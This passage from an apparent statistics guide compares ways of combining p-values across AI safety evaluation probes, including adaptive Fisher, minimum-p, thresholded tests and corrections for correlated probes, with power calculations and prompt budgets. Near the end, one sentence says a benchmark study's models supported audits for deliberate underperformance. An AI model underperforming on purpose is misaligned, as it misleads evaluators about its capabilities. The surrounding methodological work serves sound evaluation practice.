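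The difference shrinks as m grows, but it remains dangerous when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have an estimated p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them. In a probe suite, a single zero would make every partial sum infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite. The formula for the final p-value in Cai and colleagues' article also leaves the real data out of the count, although their formula for step 4 includes it. This may be a misprint, but anyone who copies the formula can get a p-value of zero.

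Individual p-values computed by shuffling can't fall below a minimum, just like those from a reference set. With 999 shuffles, no probe's R can exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9. This is a good reason to compute the individual p-values from a formula, as Cai and colleagues do, and use the shuffles only for the sums.

Even when the suite's results are very bad, the final p-value may stay above its minimum of 1/(B + 1). T has the same minimum, and a shuffled row reaches it whenever it has the largest sum in any column. Suppose the real suite has the largest S₁ to S₁₀, but the largest sums in the other 90 columns are split among three shuffled rows. All four rows then have the same T, and the final p-value is 4/(B + 1). An evaluator should therefore choose B so that 1/(B + 1) is far below the significance level. More shuffles also reduce random error. A p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of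 about 0.007 with 999 shuffles and about 0.002 with 9,999.

Geneticists need far more shuffles because testing thousands of genes requires tiny p-values. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence*, give a threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for a scan of 20,000 genes and prefer analytical approximations because shuffling is slow and imprecise at that level. This objection matters little for one release decision at the 5% or 1% level, but it would matter to a developer who tested thousands of checkpoints.

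Several shortcuts exist for that case. Cai and colleagues start with 100 shuffles per gene and multiply the number by ten only while the p-value stays below 5/B. The method in *Fast and efficient QTL mapper for thousands of molecular phenotypes* keeps shuffling until it finds a set number of stronger null results (typically 100) or reaches a limit (typically 100,000 shuffles). Both run many shuffles only for the few results that need them. Importance sampling deliberately simulates too many extreme results, then reweights them to correct for the excess. Fang and colleagues point to an R package, AWFisher, that uses a library of null distributions built this way for independent p-values. Even so, adaptive versions of Fisher's method typically need extensive simulation, according to *Using Importance Sampling to Estimate p-values in All-Subset Meta-Analysis* (2026).

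### Other ways to score the sums

Researchers use the name "adaptive Fisher" for several tests that differ mainly in step 4, so an evaluator who downloads a package should check which test it computes.

*Adaptive Fisher's Combination* (AFC), from Liang and colleagues, is essentially the test described above. It scores each sum against its own null distribution, takes the minimum and corrects that minimum using the same permutations. Liang and colleagues apply it to genetic data, shuffling one variant's values against a fixed set of traits. They show that the null distribution is the same for every variant, so they generate it once for a whole genome scan. Similarly, for a suite of independent probes with continuous p-values, one simulated table would work for every release.

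Li and Tseng's original test, which Fang and colleagues call *AFp*, scores each sum by comparing 2S_k with a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, as if the evaluator had named the k probes in advance. This makes the scores too small, but the final correction accounts for this, so the test is still valid. Li and Tseng searched every subset of studies, which means 1,023 subsets for ten studies. Checking ten partial sums gives the same answer, because the best subset of any given size always consists of the smallest p-values. *AWmeta Empowers Adaptively Weighted Transcriptomic Meta-Analysis* uses the same chi-square scores to combine gene-expression studies.

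*The Screening and Ranking Algorithm for Change-Points Detection in Multiple Samples* (Song, Min and Zhang, 2016) introduced *AFz* to find places where the number of copies of a stretch of DNA changes in several people at once. AFz measures how many standard deviations each sum S_k lies above its null mean and takes the largest value. Under the null, multiplying the gap between the ith and (i+1)th largest values of R by i, with the value after the last set to zero, gives K independent exponential variables with mean 1. S_k is a weighted sum of these variables, with weights w_i = min(1, k/i). Its mean is therefore the sum of all K weights, and its variance is the sum of their squares. The final p-value still requires simulation.

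For the two-probe example, all of these can be calculated exactly.

| Test | 0.012 and 0.60 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-p | 0.024 | 0.154 |
| Fisher | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| AF | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| AFp | 0.026 | 0.088 |
| AFz | 0.031 | 0.056 |

With two probes, AFp leans towards a single strong result because it scores the smaller p-value without correcting for having picked it. In a large suite, the bias shifts towards middle values of k. For the ten smallest p-values from 100 null probes, the negative natural logs sum to 32.6 on average, and the chi-square formula gives that sum a score of about one in a million. A faulty probe with a p-value of one in a million therefore scores no better at k = 1 than those ten null probes typically score at k = 10. The minimum-p test would give the same fault a p-value of 0.0001. Fang and colleagues study combinations of 5 to 30 p-values, where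 the distortion is smaller.

AFz has a milder bias in favour of small k, because two sums can be the same number of standard deviations above their means without being equally rare under the null. With 100 independent null probes, the sum for k = 1, which uses only the smallest p-value, reaches three standard deviations above its mean 1.2% of the time, while the sum of all 100 does so about 0.3% of the time. Fang and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of p-values and growing samples, AFp matches Fisher's method in asymptotic efficiency and AFz generally doesn't. But their theorem concerns evidence that strengthens within a fixed set of p-values, so it is of little help in choosing a test to detect one bad probe among 100. For a suite of that size, the scoring of Cai and colleagues is the better default, because a given P_k is equally rare under the null for every k.

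Song and colleagues let the analyst consider only sums of at least n₀ p-values, because faulty DNA measurements can produce a single extreme value. A broken judge prompt or a parsing error could likewise give one probe an extreme p-value. But setting n₀ above 1 also makes the test less sensitive to a real fault that appears on one probe, and an evaluator can usually find a parsing error by reading the transcripts. It seems better to leave n₀ at 1 and investigate extreme values.

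### Trying both directions

Where one direction is clearly worse, the evaluator should already be using one-sided p-values. The *directed* version that Cai and colleagues propose is for probes where a change in either direction could be bad. It runs the adaptive test separately on the two-sided p-values, the one-sided p-values for an increase, and those for a decrease. It then takes the smallest of the three values of T and uses the same shuffles to correct for that choice.

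Suppose the p-values of 0.08 and 0.09 are two-sided and come from the refusal rates on two sets of borderline medical questions. If both rates rose, the one-sided p-values for an increase are 0.04 and 0.045, and T falls from 0.043 to 0.013. After the correction, the final p-value is 0.037, compared with 0.056 for the undirected test. If one rate rose and the other fell, the one-sided tests don't help, and the final p-value becomes 0.11.

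The directed test therefore assumes that a fault will push most probes the same way. This is plausible for a general shift towards caution, but less so for unrelated behaviours. The scores must also point in the same direction on every probe. If a high score means more refusals on one probe and more compliance on another, the evaluator has to reverse one of the scores before running the test.

### Weights

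The tests so far treat all probes alike before the data come in. *Weighted AF* multiplies each R by a weight w that the analyst chooses, then sorts and adds the products. Multiplying −ln p by w is the same as replacing p with p^w, so a probe with a weight of 2 and a p-value of 0.05 counts like an unweighted probe with a p-value of 0.0025. The shuffled rows use the same weights, so the false-alarm rate doesn't change. Only the ratios between weights matter, and a weight of zero removes the probe.

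Cai and colleagues weight each genetic variant by how common it is. If a share m of the gene copies in the sample carry the rarer form, the weight is √(m(1 − m)). A variant with m = 0.5 gets about 16 times the weight of one with m = 0.001, because a sample contains few carriers of the rare variant, which makes its effect hard to estimate. The equivalent for a probe would be a weight that grows with the number of independent prompts, such as the square root of that number. A probe with 50 prompts has little chance of detecting a small change and mostly adds noise to the sum.

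Weights could also encode other things:

- **Severity.** A probe for help with biological weapons could count for more than one for excessive flattery, because missing a fault there would cost more.
- **Suspicion.** If the developer retrained the model on customer-service conversations, probes for sycophancy and false promises could get more weight than probes for cyberattacks.
- **Redundancy.** Five near-copies of one probe could share the weight of a single probe.

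These aims can conflict. The most severe behaviours are often the rarest, so their probes may need a high weight for severity and a low one for information. A large weight makes the suite more sensitive to one probe and less sensitive to the others, but it doesn't make that probe's evidence any stronger.

In the two-probe example, doubling one probe's weight lowers the final p-value from 0.032 to 0.015 if that probe has the p-value of 0.012 and the other has 0.60. If the results are swapped, the final p-value rises to 0.14, and the evaluator misses a fault that equal weights would have caught.

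The evaluator must therefore fix the weights before seeing the results. Someone who could choose them afterwards would always put the larger weight on the stronger result and report 0.015. In the extreme case, they would give all the weight to the smallest p-value, which amounts to testing each probe separately with no correction. The adaptive test also uses the data to decide which probes to include, but its p-value accounts for this because the test repeats the decision in every shuffled row. An analyst's judgement after seeing the results can't be corrected for in this way, because the analyst can't repeat it 10,000 times.

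The weights can still use information from the data that shuffling doesn't change. Cai and colleagues calculate how common a variant is from everyone in the sample, whether or not they have the disease, so their weights stay the same in every shuffle. An evaluator could likewise use the number of prompts or the variance of all the scores from both model versions together. If a weight depends on which version produced which score, the program has to recompute it after every shuffle.

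An evaluator who can't settle on one set of weights can name several in advance. Zhang and Wu propose a test that calculates a weighted Fisher sum for each candidate set, takes the smallest p-value and corrects for having selected it. The evaluator could do the same with weighted AF, using one set of weights based on severity, one based on the amount of data and one that treats all probes equally. Every extra set makes the correction larger, so a few well-motivated candidates should work better than dozens.

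## Power when few or many probes are affected

*z* is a convenient scale for the size of a fault. It is the difference between two models' scores on a probe, divided by the standard error of that difference. If nothing has changed, *z* averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. A fault shifts that average, and more prompts make the shift larger.

Suppose one of 100 independent probes has a z of 4. Its one-sided p-value is 0.00003, which the minimum-p test corrects to 0.003. In Fisher's sum, this probe contributes 21 and the other 99 contribute about 198. The total is typically about 219 on 200 degrees of freedom, which gives a combined p-value of 0.17. Fisher's method would miss the fault, even though it is easy to see in the individual results.

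If a weak fault shifts all 100 probes by half a standard error, no single result looks alarming. But Fisher's sum averages about 306, which gives a combined p-value of around two in a million. The minimum-p test rejects only when some probe exceeds a z of 3.28, which happens 24% of the time.

The table gives the power of each test at the 5% level for four faults. The shifts are averages, so a probe with a shift of 4 will score 3 in some runs and 5 in others.

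| Probes affected, out of 100 | Average shift in z | Minimum-p power | Fisher power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 77% | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 44% | 46% |
| 10 | 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 24% | over 99% |

AF should have acceptable power in the first and last rows. With 100 independent probes, it rejects at the 5% level when the smallest P_k is below about 0.015, according to a rough calculation that treats the partial sums as jointly normal. AF therefore has at least as much power as either a minimum-p test or Fisher's method run at the 1.5% level. Its power is at least about 65% against the single strong fault and about 99% against the weak general one. Choosing the minimum-p test or Fisher's method in advance would give slightly more power if the evaluator expected the right kind of fault, but far less if not.

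The second row, with five moderate faults, is a harder case. A sum of the ten or so smallest p-values would be more sensitive to these faults than either classical test. AF includes that sum but loses much of the added sensitivity because it has to meet the stricter cutoff.

### Simulations

Fang and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison of the adaptive and classical tests. They drew 10, 20, 40 or 80 independent normal scores, gave between 10% and 70% of them the same nonzero mean, and tested at the 1% level. For each setting they chose the smallest effect at which the best test reached 50% power, so that differences in power between the tests would be visible. AFp, the version that evaluates each sum against an ordinary chi-square distribution, had clearly more power than Fisher's method when fewer than about 30% of the scores carried a signal. Fisher's method had the most power of all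 the tests when more than about 50% did.

These simulations don't cover the case that worries a safety evaluator most, which is one faulty probe in a large suite. With 80 scores, the sparsest setting still had eight signals. The simulations tested a single signal only among ten scores, where AFp and AFz came close to the minimum-p test in power. In a larger suite, AFp's bias towards middle values of k should hurt it most when only one probe is faulty.

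Cai and colleagues tested the weighted version of AF on larger and sparser sets. They simulated 50 to 500 genetic variants in 1,000 people, with strong correlations between neighbouring variants, and repeated each setting 5,000 times. When 20% of the variants had an effect, weighted AF and SKAT, a popular test based on a sum of squared scores, had the highest power, and the minimum-p test had much less. When 2% had an effect, the minimum-p test had the highest power and weighted AF came second, with about 5% more power than SKAT and the other adaptive tests.

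Some of AF's advantage over SKAT may come from the weights. Weighted AF favoured common variants, whose effects are easier to estimate, while SKAT gave all variants equal weight. The weights don't explain why AF had less power than the minimum-p test in the sparse case, but the calculation for one faulty probe would predict that result.

Liang and colleagues simulated 20 correlated traits, with 1,000 repetitions and a significance level of 0.1%. The variant affected one trait in two scenarios, five traits in one, ten in one, and all 20 in two. Their version of AF was the most powerful test when the variant affected five or ten traits, and close to the best in the other four scenarios. Fisher's method was much less powerful than the best tests when one trait was affected, as was the minimum-p test when all 20 were.

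In Liang and colleagues' simulations, AF was still more powerful than Fisher's method when half the traits were affected, whereas in Fang and colleagues' study Fisher's method became more powerful at roughly that point. Correlation is a likely reason for the difference. Fisher's method lost power as Liang and colleagues increased the correlation between groups of traits, while AF's power barely changed when the variant affected only some of them.

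*Global Testing of Gaussian Means by Combining Marginal and Conditional Evidence* (Ghosh, Dobriban and Sarkar, 2026) included a setting with 50 independent measurements, one of which had a mean of 3.5 standard errors. The minimum-p test detected it 61.7% of the time, and a test based on the sum of all the squares detected it 32.7% of the time. Z-TopK, which standardises the sum of the k largest squared scores for each k up to 40 and takes the maximum, detected it 58.4% of the time. Z-TopK works much like AFz, though it isn't AF, and searching over k lowered its power here by only about three percentage points relative to the minimum-p test.

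Related work on sums of the largest test statistics, known as L-statistics, has focused on cases between very few and very many affected coordinates. According to *Adaptive L-statistics for high dimensional test problem* (2024), the best number of terms to sum is the number of affected coordinates, which nobody knows in advance. *Analytically Calibrated Upper L-Statistics for High-Dimensional Mean Change-Point Testing* (2026) combines a few sums of different lengths to detect a change over time in 200 measurements. In simulations where between 1 and 180 of the measurements changed, the combination's power stayed close to that of its stronger component over a wide range, without a marked loss when an intermediate number changed.

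A few values of k may therefore be enough for a probe suite too. With 100 independent null probes, the sums for k = 3 and k = 10 have a correlation of about 0.88, so the sums for k = 4 to 9 add little information. An evaluator who used only k = 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 would probably lose almost no power, though the full search takes so little computation that shortening it is rarely worthwhile.

Despite its similar name, the "Fisher adaptive test" in *Adaptive adequacy testing of high-dimensional factor-augmented regression model* (2025) combines one quadratic test and one maximum test, without searching over partial sums. Its results still support the general idea of adaptive combination, since it kept its power across sparse and dense signals while the maximum-type tests lost power as signals became denser.

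### Bahadur optimality

Besides running simulations, statisticians compare tests by how much data each needs to reach a very small significance level. When a fault is real, the p-value of a reasonable test shrinks roughly exponentially as the sample size n grows, so −(2/n) ln p approaches a constant, called the test's *exact slope*. For a z-test of whether a mean μ is zero, with a known variance of 1, the slope is μ². A test with twice the slope of another needs half as much data to reach the same very small significance level.

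For a fixed set of independent probes with equal sample sizes n, no combination of p-values can have a slope greater than the sum of the individual probes' slopes. A combination that reaches this bound is *Bahadur optimal*. Fisher's method reaches it because it adds the logarithms of the p-values, and the noise from null probes stays bounded while the evidence from faulty ones grows with n. The minimum-p test's slope is only the largest of the individual slopes, so if ten probes are equally affected, it needs about ten times as much data as Fisher's method in large samples.

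AFp also reaches the limit. The chi-square p-value for a sum S_k is e^(−S_k) multiplied by a polynomial in S_k. As n grows, S_k grows in proportion and the exponential dominates the polynomial, so the penalty for including k terms instead of one becomes negligible. When k equals the number of affected probes, S_k contains all the evidence. The final correction for choosing k multiplies the p-value by at most a constant, which also becomes negligible.

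AFz fails because it divides each sum's excess over its null mean by its standard deviation, B_k, which increases with k. Under the null, a very large AFz value is most likely to come from the smallest p-value alone, because B₁ is the smallest divisor. This limits how significant a large value from any other sum can be. In the limit, a sum of k terms keeps only the fraction B₁/B_k of its slope. AFz therefore keeps its full slope if only one probe is affected. With two equally affected probes and no others, the fraction is 0.79, so AFz needs about 26% more data than Fisher's method.

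By the same reasoning, AF with Cai and colleagues' scoring is Bahadur optimal, because its final p-value is at most K times the smallest P_k. For AFp, the equivalent bound replaces K with the number of possible subsets of probes, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 probes. This number is a constant, so it doesn't affect the theoretical result, but an evaluator with 100 probes and a thousand prompts per probe can't ignore it.

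*TFisher Tests* raises another objection, that Bahadur efficiency leaves out how much a statistic varies when the fault is real. In the paper's version of the theory, where the number of p-values grows, the most efficient cutoff for discarding large p-values does not depend on the share of p-values that carry signal. An evaluator choosing between tests for sparse and dense faults needs to know how the best cutoff changes with that share. The paper proposes a measure that includes the missing variance, and under that measure the best cutoff is lower when signals are rarer.

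### Fisher's method with a threshold

TFisher tests drop p-values above a cutoff τ instead of keeping a chosen number of the smallest ones. The simplest version uses *hard thresholding*. With τ = 0.05, a p-value just below the cutoff adds 6 to the sum and one just above it adds nothing. *Soft thresholding* removes this jump by adding −2 ln(p/τ) for every p-value below the cutoff. A p-value of 0.05 adds 0, one of 0.01 adds 3.2, and one of 0.0001 adds 12.4.

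With 100 independent probes and τ = 0.05, the soft-threshold sum exceeds 21.7 in 5% of cases under the null. By calculation, it would detect the four faults in the table above about 61%, 61%, 92% and 76% of the time. It beats both classical tests in the two middle rows, where five or ten probes shift by 2, but it is well behind the minimum-p test when one probe shifts strongly and Fisher's method when many shift weakly.

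The best cutoff depends on how many signals there are and how strong they are. *TFisher Tests* found that the best cutoff falls as the effects get stronger, so neither the traditional 0.05 nor the true proportion of signals is a reliable choice. The omnibus version tries several cutoffs, such as 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, then takes the smallest p-value and corrects for having tried several. In the paper's simulations, it was often close to the best test and never the worst.

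*TFisher Tests* reports that the soft-threshold omnibus test beat the adaptive rank truncated product, a close relative of AF, in every setting. But a later study with two of the same researchers, *Simultaneous detection of novel genes and SNPs by adaptive p-value combination* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), found that the two tests had very similar power on sets of 100 correlated variants. Fang and colleagues also found AFp and the omnibus threshold tests comparable. The main advantage of the omnibus test is that analysts can calculate its p-value from a formula instead of by shuffling.

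Thresholding has a clearer benefit when many null p-values are close to 1, as they are for probes with generous tolerances. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes a truncated Fisher test that conditions on which p-values fall below the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.05, one probe has a p-value of 0.00003, and the other 99 are all far above the cutoff. The test uses only the p-value below the cutoff and divides it by 0.05, which gives a combined p-value of about 0.0006. The minimum-p test gives 0.003 because it corrects for all 100 probes, and ordinary Fisher gives almost exactly 1.

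The conditional test requires the p-values to be independent and the evaluator to fix the cutoff in advance. A null p-value that falls below the cutoff must also be no more likely to be extremely small than a uniform p-value that falls below it.

### Higher criticism

Donoho and Jin introduced *higher criticism* in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004). It compares the number of p-values at or below each possible cutoff with the number expected under the null. If six of 100 probes have p-values at or below 0.01, where chance would produce one, the excess is five standard deviations. The test takes the largest such excess over all cutoffs.

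Higher criticism works best when a small minority of a large set of probes have effects too weak to stand out individually. Donoho and Jin proved that, as the number of tests K grows, higher criticism succeeds wherever a likelihood ratio test would, without needing to know the number and size of the effects as that test does. By the same theory, the minimum-p test is also optimal when there are fewer effects than the fourth root of K, but not when the number is between the fourth root and the square root. For 100 probes those boundaries are about three and ten, although theorems about infinitely many tests are only a rough guide at that size.

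In a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), Donoho and Jin also describe a region where effects are so rare or so weak that no test can detect them. One probe out of 100 with a shift of 1 is an example, because about 16 of the null probes will have a z above 1 by chance.

On suites of realistic size, higher criticism gives too much weight to very small p-values. If the smallest of 100 p-values is 0.0001, the formula gives an excess of 9.9 standard deviations, although a minimum that small occurs in 1% of null suites. Six p-values at or below 0.01 give an excess of only 5.0, even though that pattern is rarer, occurring in about 0.05% of null suites. AF avoids this because it converts each sum to a probability before comparing it with the others.

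Some versions of higher criticism avoid the problem by ignoring p-values below 1/K, but they can then miss a single severe fault. Ghosh and colleagues used such a version in the setting with one affected measurement out of 50, and its 11% power reflects the restriction more than higher criticism itself. Cai and colleagues report from their earlier simulations that AF can be much more powerful than higher criticism in finite samples. *A powerful microbial group association test based on the higher criticism analysis* modifies the higher criticism statistic because the original loses power when many effects are present.

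### The Fisher ensemble

In simulations, Fang and colleagues found that Fisher's method and AFp were each strong where the other was weak, so they combined the two. They first converted both p-values to scores with a heavy-tailed distribution, a form of Cauchy combination, and averaged the scores. The published version, Fang, Chang and Tseng (2024), *On p-Value Combination of Independent and Nonsparse Signals*, uses the harmonic mean instead. In both versions, a small p-value dominates the result. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.003 and 0.17 is about 0.006, twice the smaller p-value.

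In simulations, the ensemble's power was close to that of the better of its two components at every proportion of signals. Fang and colleagues tried adding the minimum-p test as a third component. This improved power when there was one signal but greatly reduced it when signals were frequent.

They then looked for genes whose activity changes with age in 16 mouse tissues. Out of 8,932 genes, Fisher's method identified 576, AFp 452 and the ensemble 598. The 197 genes found by Fisher's method but not AFp tended to change in more tissues, while the 73 found only by AFp tended to change in fewer. This matches the simulations, although a longer list doesn't prove greater power when nobody knows which genes truly change.

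The ensemble is less useful for a suite of 100 probes if the evaluator already uses AF as Cai and colleagues score it, since AF's candidates include Fisher's full sum. Combining AF with Fisher's method would mainly give extra weight to dense faults. This could be sensible after a change that affects the whole model, such as compressing its weights to save memory.

### What power costs in prompts

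Suppose a model misbehaved on 1% of prompts before an update and 3% after it. For that probe to have an average z of 4, the evaluator needs

n = 4² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.02² = 1,560

independent prompts per model. Repeating the same prompts adds less information than writing new ones. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number if they tend to fail on the same ones. Smaller changes are much more expensive, and an increase from 1% to 2% would take 4,720.

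When only one probe is faulty, a larger suite requires more prompts on that probe. The next table gives the number needed for an 80% chance that the probe crosses the minimum-p threshold, again for an increase from 1% to 3%.

| Probes in the suite | Threshold for z | Average z needed | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 2.49 | 600 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 3.41 | 1,130 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 4.12 | 1,660 |
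| 1,000 | 3.88 | 4.73 | 2,180 |

Going from 100 probes to 1,000 raises the number of prompts needed on the faulty probe by less than a third, because the chance that a null probe's score exceeds z falls roughly like e^(−z²/2). With K null probes, the threshold must be high enough to keep K times this chance small, so it grows roughly as √(2 ln K), which is 3.0 for 100 probes and 3.7 for 1,000.

Fisher's method is much more sensitive to irrelevant probes. The random variation in its sum grows as the square root of K, while one faulty probe contributes roughly z², so the z required for detection grows roughly as the fourth root of K. If every other probe is at its null average, one faulty probe must have a z of about 5.5 to push the sum over the 5% threshold in a suite of 100 probes, and about 10 in a suite of 1,000.

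AF is much closer to the minimum-p test here. For 100 probes, its cutoff of roughly 0.015 corresponds to a threshold of 3.61 for a single probe. Reaching an 80% chance of crossing that threshold takes about 1,930 prompts, 17% more than the minimum-p test requires. The 17% is an upper limit, because AF's longer sums sometimes detect the fault when the smallest p-value doesn't.

Detecting a fault that affects every probe takes far fewer prompts per probe than detecting a fault on just one. If the misbehaviour rate rises from 10% to 12% on only one probe, an average z of 4 requires about 7,800 prompts per model on that probe. If the same rise occurs on all 100 probes, about 120 prompts per model on each probe give each an average z of 0.5, which Fisher's method and AF detect about 99% of the time. An evaluator who worries only about general decline can therefore run a wide suite with few prompts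 on each probe, but that suite would almost certainly miss the same increase on a single probe.

Irrelevant probes also use up prompts. Suppose an evaluator can collect 166,000 responses per model, enough for 1,660 on each of 100 probes. Adding 100 probes that can't reveal the fault, with 1,660 prompts on each, raises the minimum-p threshold only from 3.28 to 3.47, and about 9% more prompts on the affected probe would offset the increase. But if the evaluator divides the original budget equally among all 200 probes, each gets 830 prompts. The chance that the affected probe crosses the threshold then falls from 80% to 29%, almost entirely because it has half as much data.

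## When probes are correlated

The power figures above assume independent probes, which few suites have. When probes are correlated, cutoffs derived for independent probes are wrong and usually allow too many false alarms. An evaluator can correct the cutoffs, but correlated probes still provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

### Copies of one probe

Suppose an evaluator runs the same probe twice under two names and applies the 5% cutoffs for two independent probes. Fisher's method rejects when the product of the p-values is below 0.0087. Because the two p-values are equal, it rejects whenever they are below the square root of 0.0087, so its false-alarm rate is 9.3%. AF rejects when the smaller p-value is below 0.0193 or the product is below 0.0063. The second condition is easier to meet when the probes are identical, so AF's false-alarm rate is the square root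 of 0.0063, or 7.9%. The minimum-p test has a false-alarm rate of only 2.5%, because it corrects for two probes when there is one.

More copies make this worse. For 20 independent probes, the 5% cutoff for Fisher's sum is 55.8. Twenty identical probes exceed it whenever their common p-value is below 0.25, so the false-alarm rate is about 25%. A stricter significance level hardly helps. At a nominal 0.1%, the cutoff rises to 73.4, which the copies exceed whenever their p-value is below 0.16, so the false-alarm rate is about 16%, or 160 times the nominal rate. With 100 copies at the 5% level, Fisher's false-alarm rate is 31% and AF's is about 29%, while the minimum-p test almost never rejects.

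These figures apply to AF only when the evaluator takes its cutoffs from a table computed for independent probes. The permutation version doesn't have this problem.

### Partial correlation

Real probes usually overlap only in part. A method that Brown published in 1975 handles this case by changing the distribution to which Fisher's sum is compared. The sum has a null mean of 2K whatever the correlation, but positive correlation increases its variance V. Brown's method replaces the usual chi-square distribution with c times a chi-square variable with f degrees of freedom, and chooses c and f to match the mean and the variance:

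c = V / (4K)

f = 8K² / V.

V is 4K plus the covariances between the terms −2 ln p for all ordered pairs of probes. For one-sided p-values from normal test statistics with correlation ρ, Zhang and Wu give a formula by Kost and McDermott:

covariance ≈ 3.263ρ + 0.710ρ² + 0.027ρ³.

With 20 probes and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the covariance is 1.04 per pair. There are 380 ordered pairs, so V rises from 80 to about 477. This gives f = 6.7, the degrees of freedom that Fisher's sum would have with about 3.4 independent probes. The 5% cutoff should be about 81. An evaluator who keeps the cutoff for independent probes, 55.8, will have a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

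The next table extends the calculation to other correlations and to 100 probes, always with the uncorrected 5% cutoff.

| Correlation between every pair | 20 probes behave like | Fisher's false-alarm rate | 100 probes behave like | Fisher's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 14% | 10.8 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 20% | 3.7 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 23% | 2.2 | 32% |
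| 1 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 31% |

A correlation of 0.1 between two probes would be hard to notice in a scatter plot, but across 100 probes it raises the false-alarm rate fivefold, because each of the 9,900 ordered pairs adds a little variance. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 20 probes to 100 adds the equivalent of only 0.3 of an independent probe, and no number of probes would be equivalent to more than 3.8 independent ones.

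Correlation affects two-sided p-values less, because their covariance depends mainly on the square of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the covariance is about 0.35, so 20 probes behave like 7.5 independent ones and the uncorrected false-positive rate is about 14%. The sign of the correlation matters only for one-sided p-values, where negative correlation makes Fisher's method too conservative.

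Simulations agree with these calculations. In *An efficient genome-wide association test for multivariate phenotypes*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2016) simulated five equally correlated traits in 100 people, 10,000 times per setting, and computed two-sided p-values. Fisher's method, with the cutoff for independent p-values, had false-alarm rates of 6.3%, 9.4% and 12.6% at correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Brown's approximation predicts about 10% at a correlation of 0.5.

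### Where the correlation comes from

The most obvious source of correlation is a shared transcript, as in Anthropic's audit, where one lie could raise several of the judge's scores. Probes that use the same prompts but sample separate responses can also be correlated, because the difference between the two models may depend on the prompt. If two probes of equal size share half their prompts, the correlation between their test errors is half what it would be with full overlap.

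Sharing a baseline can make probes substantially correlated. Suppose five probes each measure how much a different kind of pressure reduces a model's honesty, by comparing their own set of responses with the same set of neutral responses. If all the sets are equally noisy, half the variance of each comparison comes from the neutral set, so every pair of probes has a correlation of 0.5. Collecting a separate neutral set for each probe removes this correlation, and spending the same money on one larger shared set would reduce it.

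Classifiers that read a model's internal activations are often trained separately for each layer. In the usual transformer design, each layer adds its output to a running total, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. Forty classifiers trained for the same purpose on forty layers may therefore provide only about as much evidence as a handful of independent probes.

Judges are harder to handle. A judge's independent random mistakes add noise but no correlation. But if the judge rates long answers as more evasive and the new model writes longer answers, every probe that uses this judge will move in the same direction. A permutation test will correctly detect this as a real difference in scores, though it isn't a difference in safety, and no adjustment for correlation removes it. The evaluator needs a second judge or human ratings of a sample.

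### Test errors and true scores

"Correlation between probes" can refer to correlation between test errors or between true scores. Suppose one benchmark covers harmful requests and another covers flattery, with no prompts in common. If an evaluator tests a single model repeatedly on fresh prompts, each score will vary by chance, and the errors on the two benchmarks will be independent. But across 100 different models, the true scores may still be correlated, because the carefully trained models may do well on both benchmarks.

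Under the same-as-reference null and the tolerance null, the models under test and their true scores are fixed. Only the test errors vary, so only their correlation affects the false-alarm rate. Under the typical-model null, the new model is one more draw from a population of models. The p-values then vary mostly because models really differ, so the correlation between probes across models matters.

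Most published correlations between safety benchmarks are of this second kind. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest psychometric study of them so far. It uses responses from 192 language models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks, with one response per item at zero temperature. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, treats each model as a test-taker with a hidden ability θ. The probability of a safe response to an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the logistic function, b is the item's difficulty and a measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak models.

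They estimated every model's ability on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score for every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%:

- *Refusal strictness* covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, is at the opposite end.
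- *Truthfulness* covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is nearly independent of refusal strictness.
- *Contextual harm* covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, and each correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. The number of factors is less certain than the headline suggests, since some selection criteria favoured two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as robust. They also used the fitted models to shorten the benchmarks to three tests of 25 items each, which recovered the three abilities from under 2% of the items. The fitted models also supported audits for deliberate underperformance and undisclosed changes of model.

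Fisher's ordinary cutoff is right for a release test that compares a new model with its predecessor on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, provided the two probes use different prompts and separate responses. The 0.89 correlation across models doesn't change this, because the test errors are independent. If the evaluator instead ranks the new model against the 134 others, the two p-values will have a correlation near 0.89. By Brown's approximation, the false-alarm rate for the pair is then about 9%, nearly as high as for two copies of one probe.

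For a release test, the study suggests how a fault might affect several probes at once. If models that are weak on HarmBench are nearly always weak on SORRY-Bench too, a fault that makes a model more compliant will probably worsen both scores. It should also improve the OR-Bench-Hard score, so a one-sided test for harm would get two bad results and one good one. This matters for the test's power and the choice of weights. But it is only a guess, because differences between 134 models from many developers may not resemble the effect of one bad training run.

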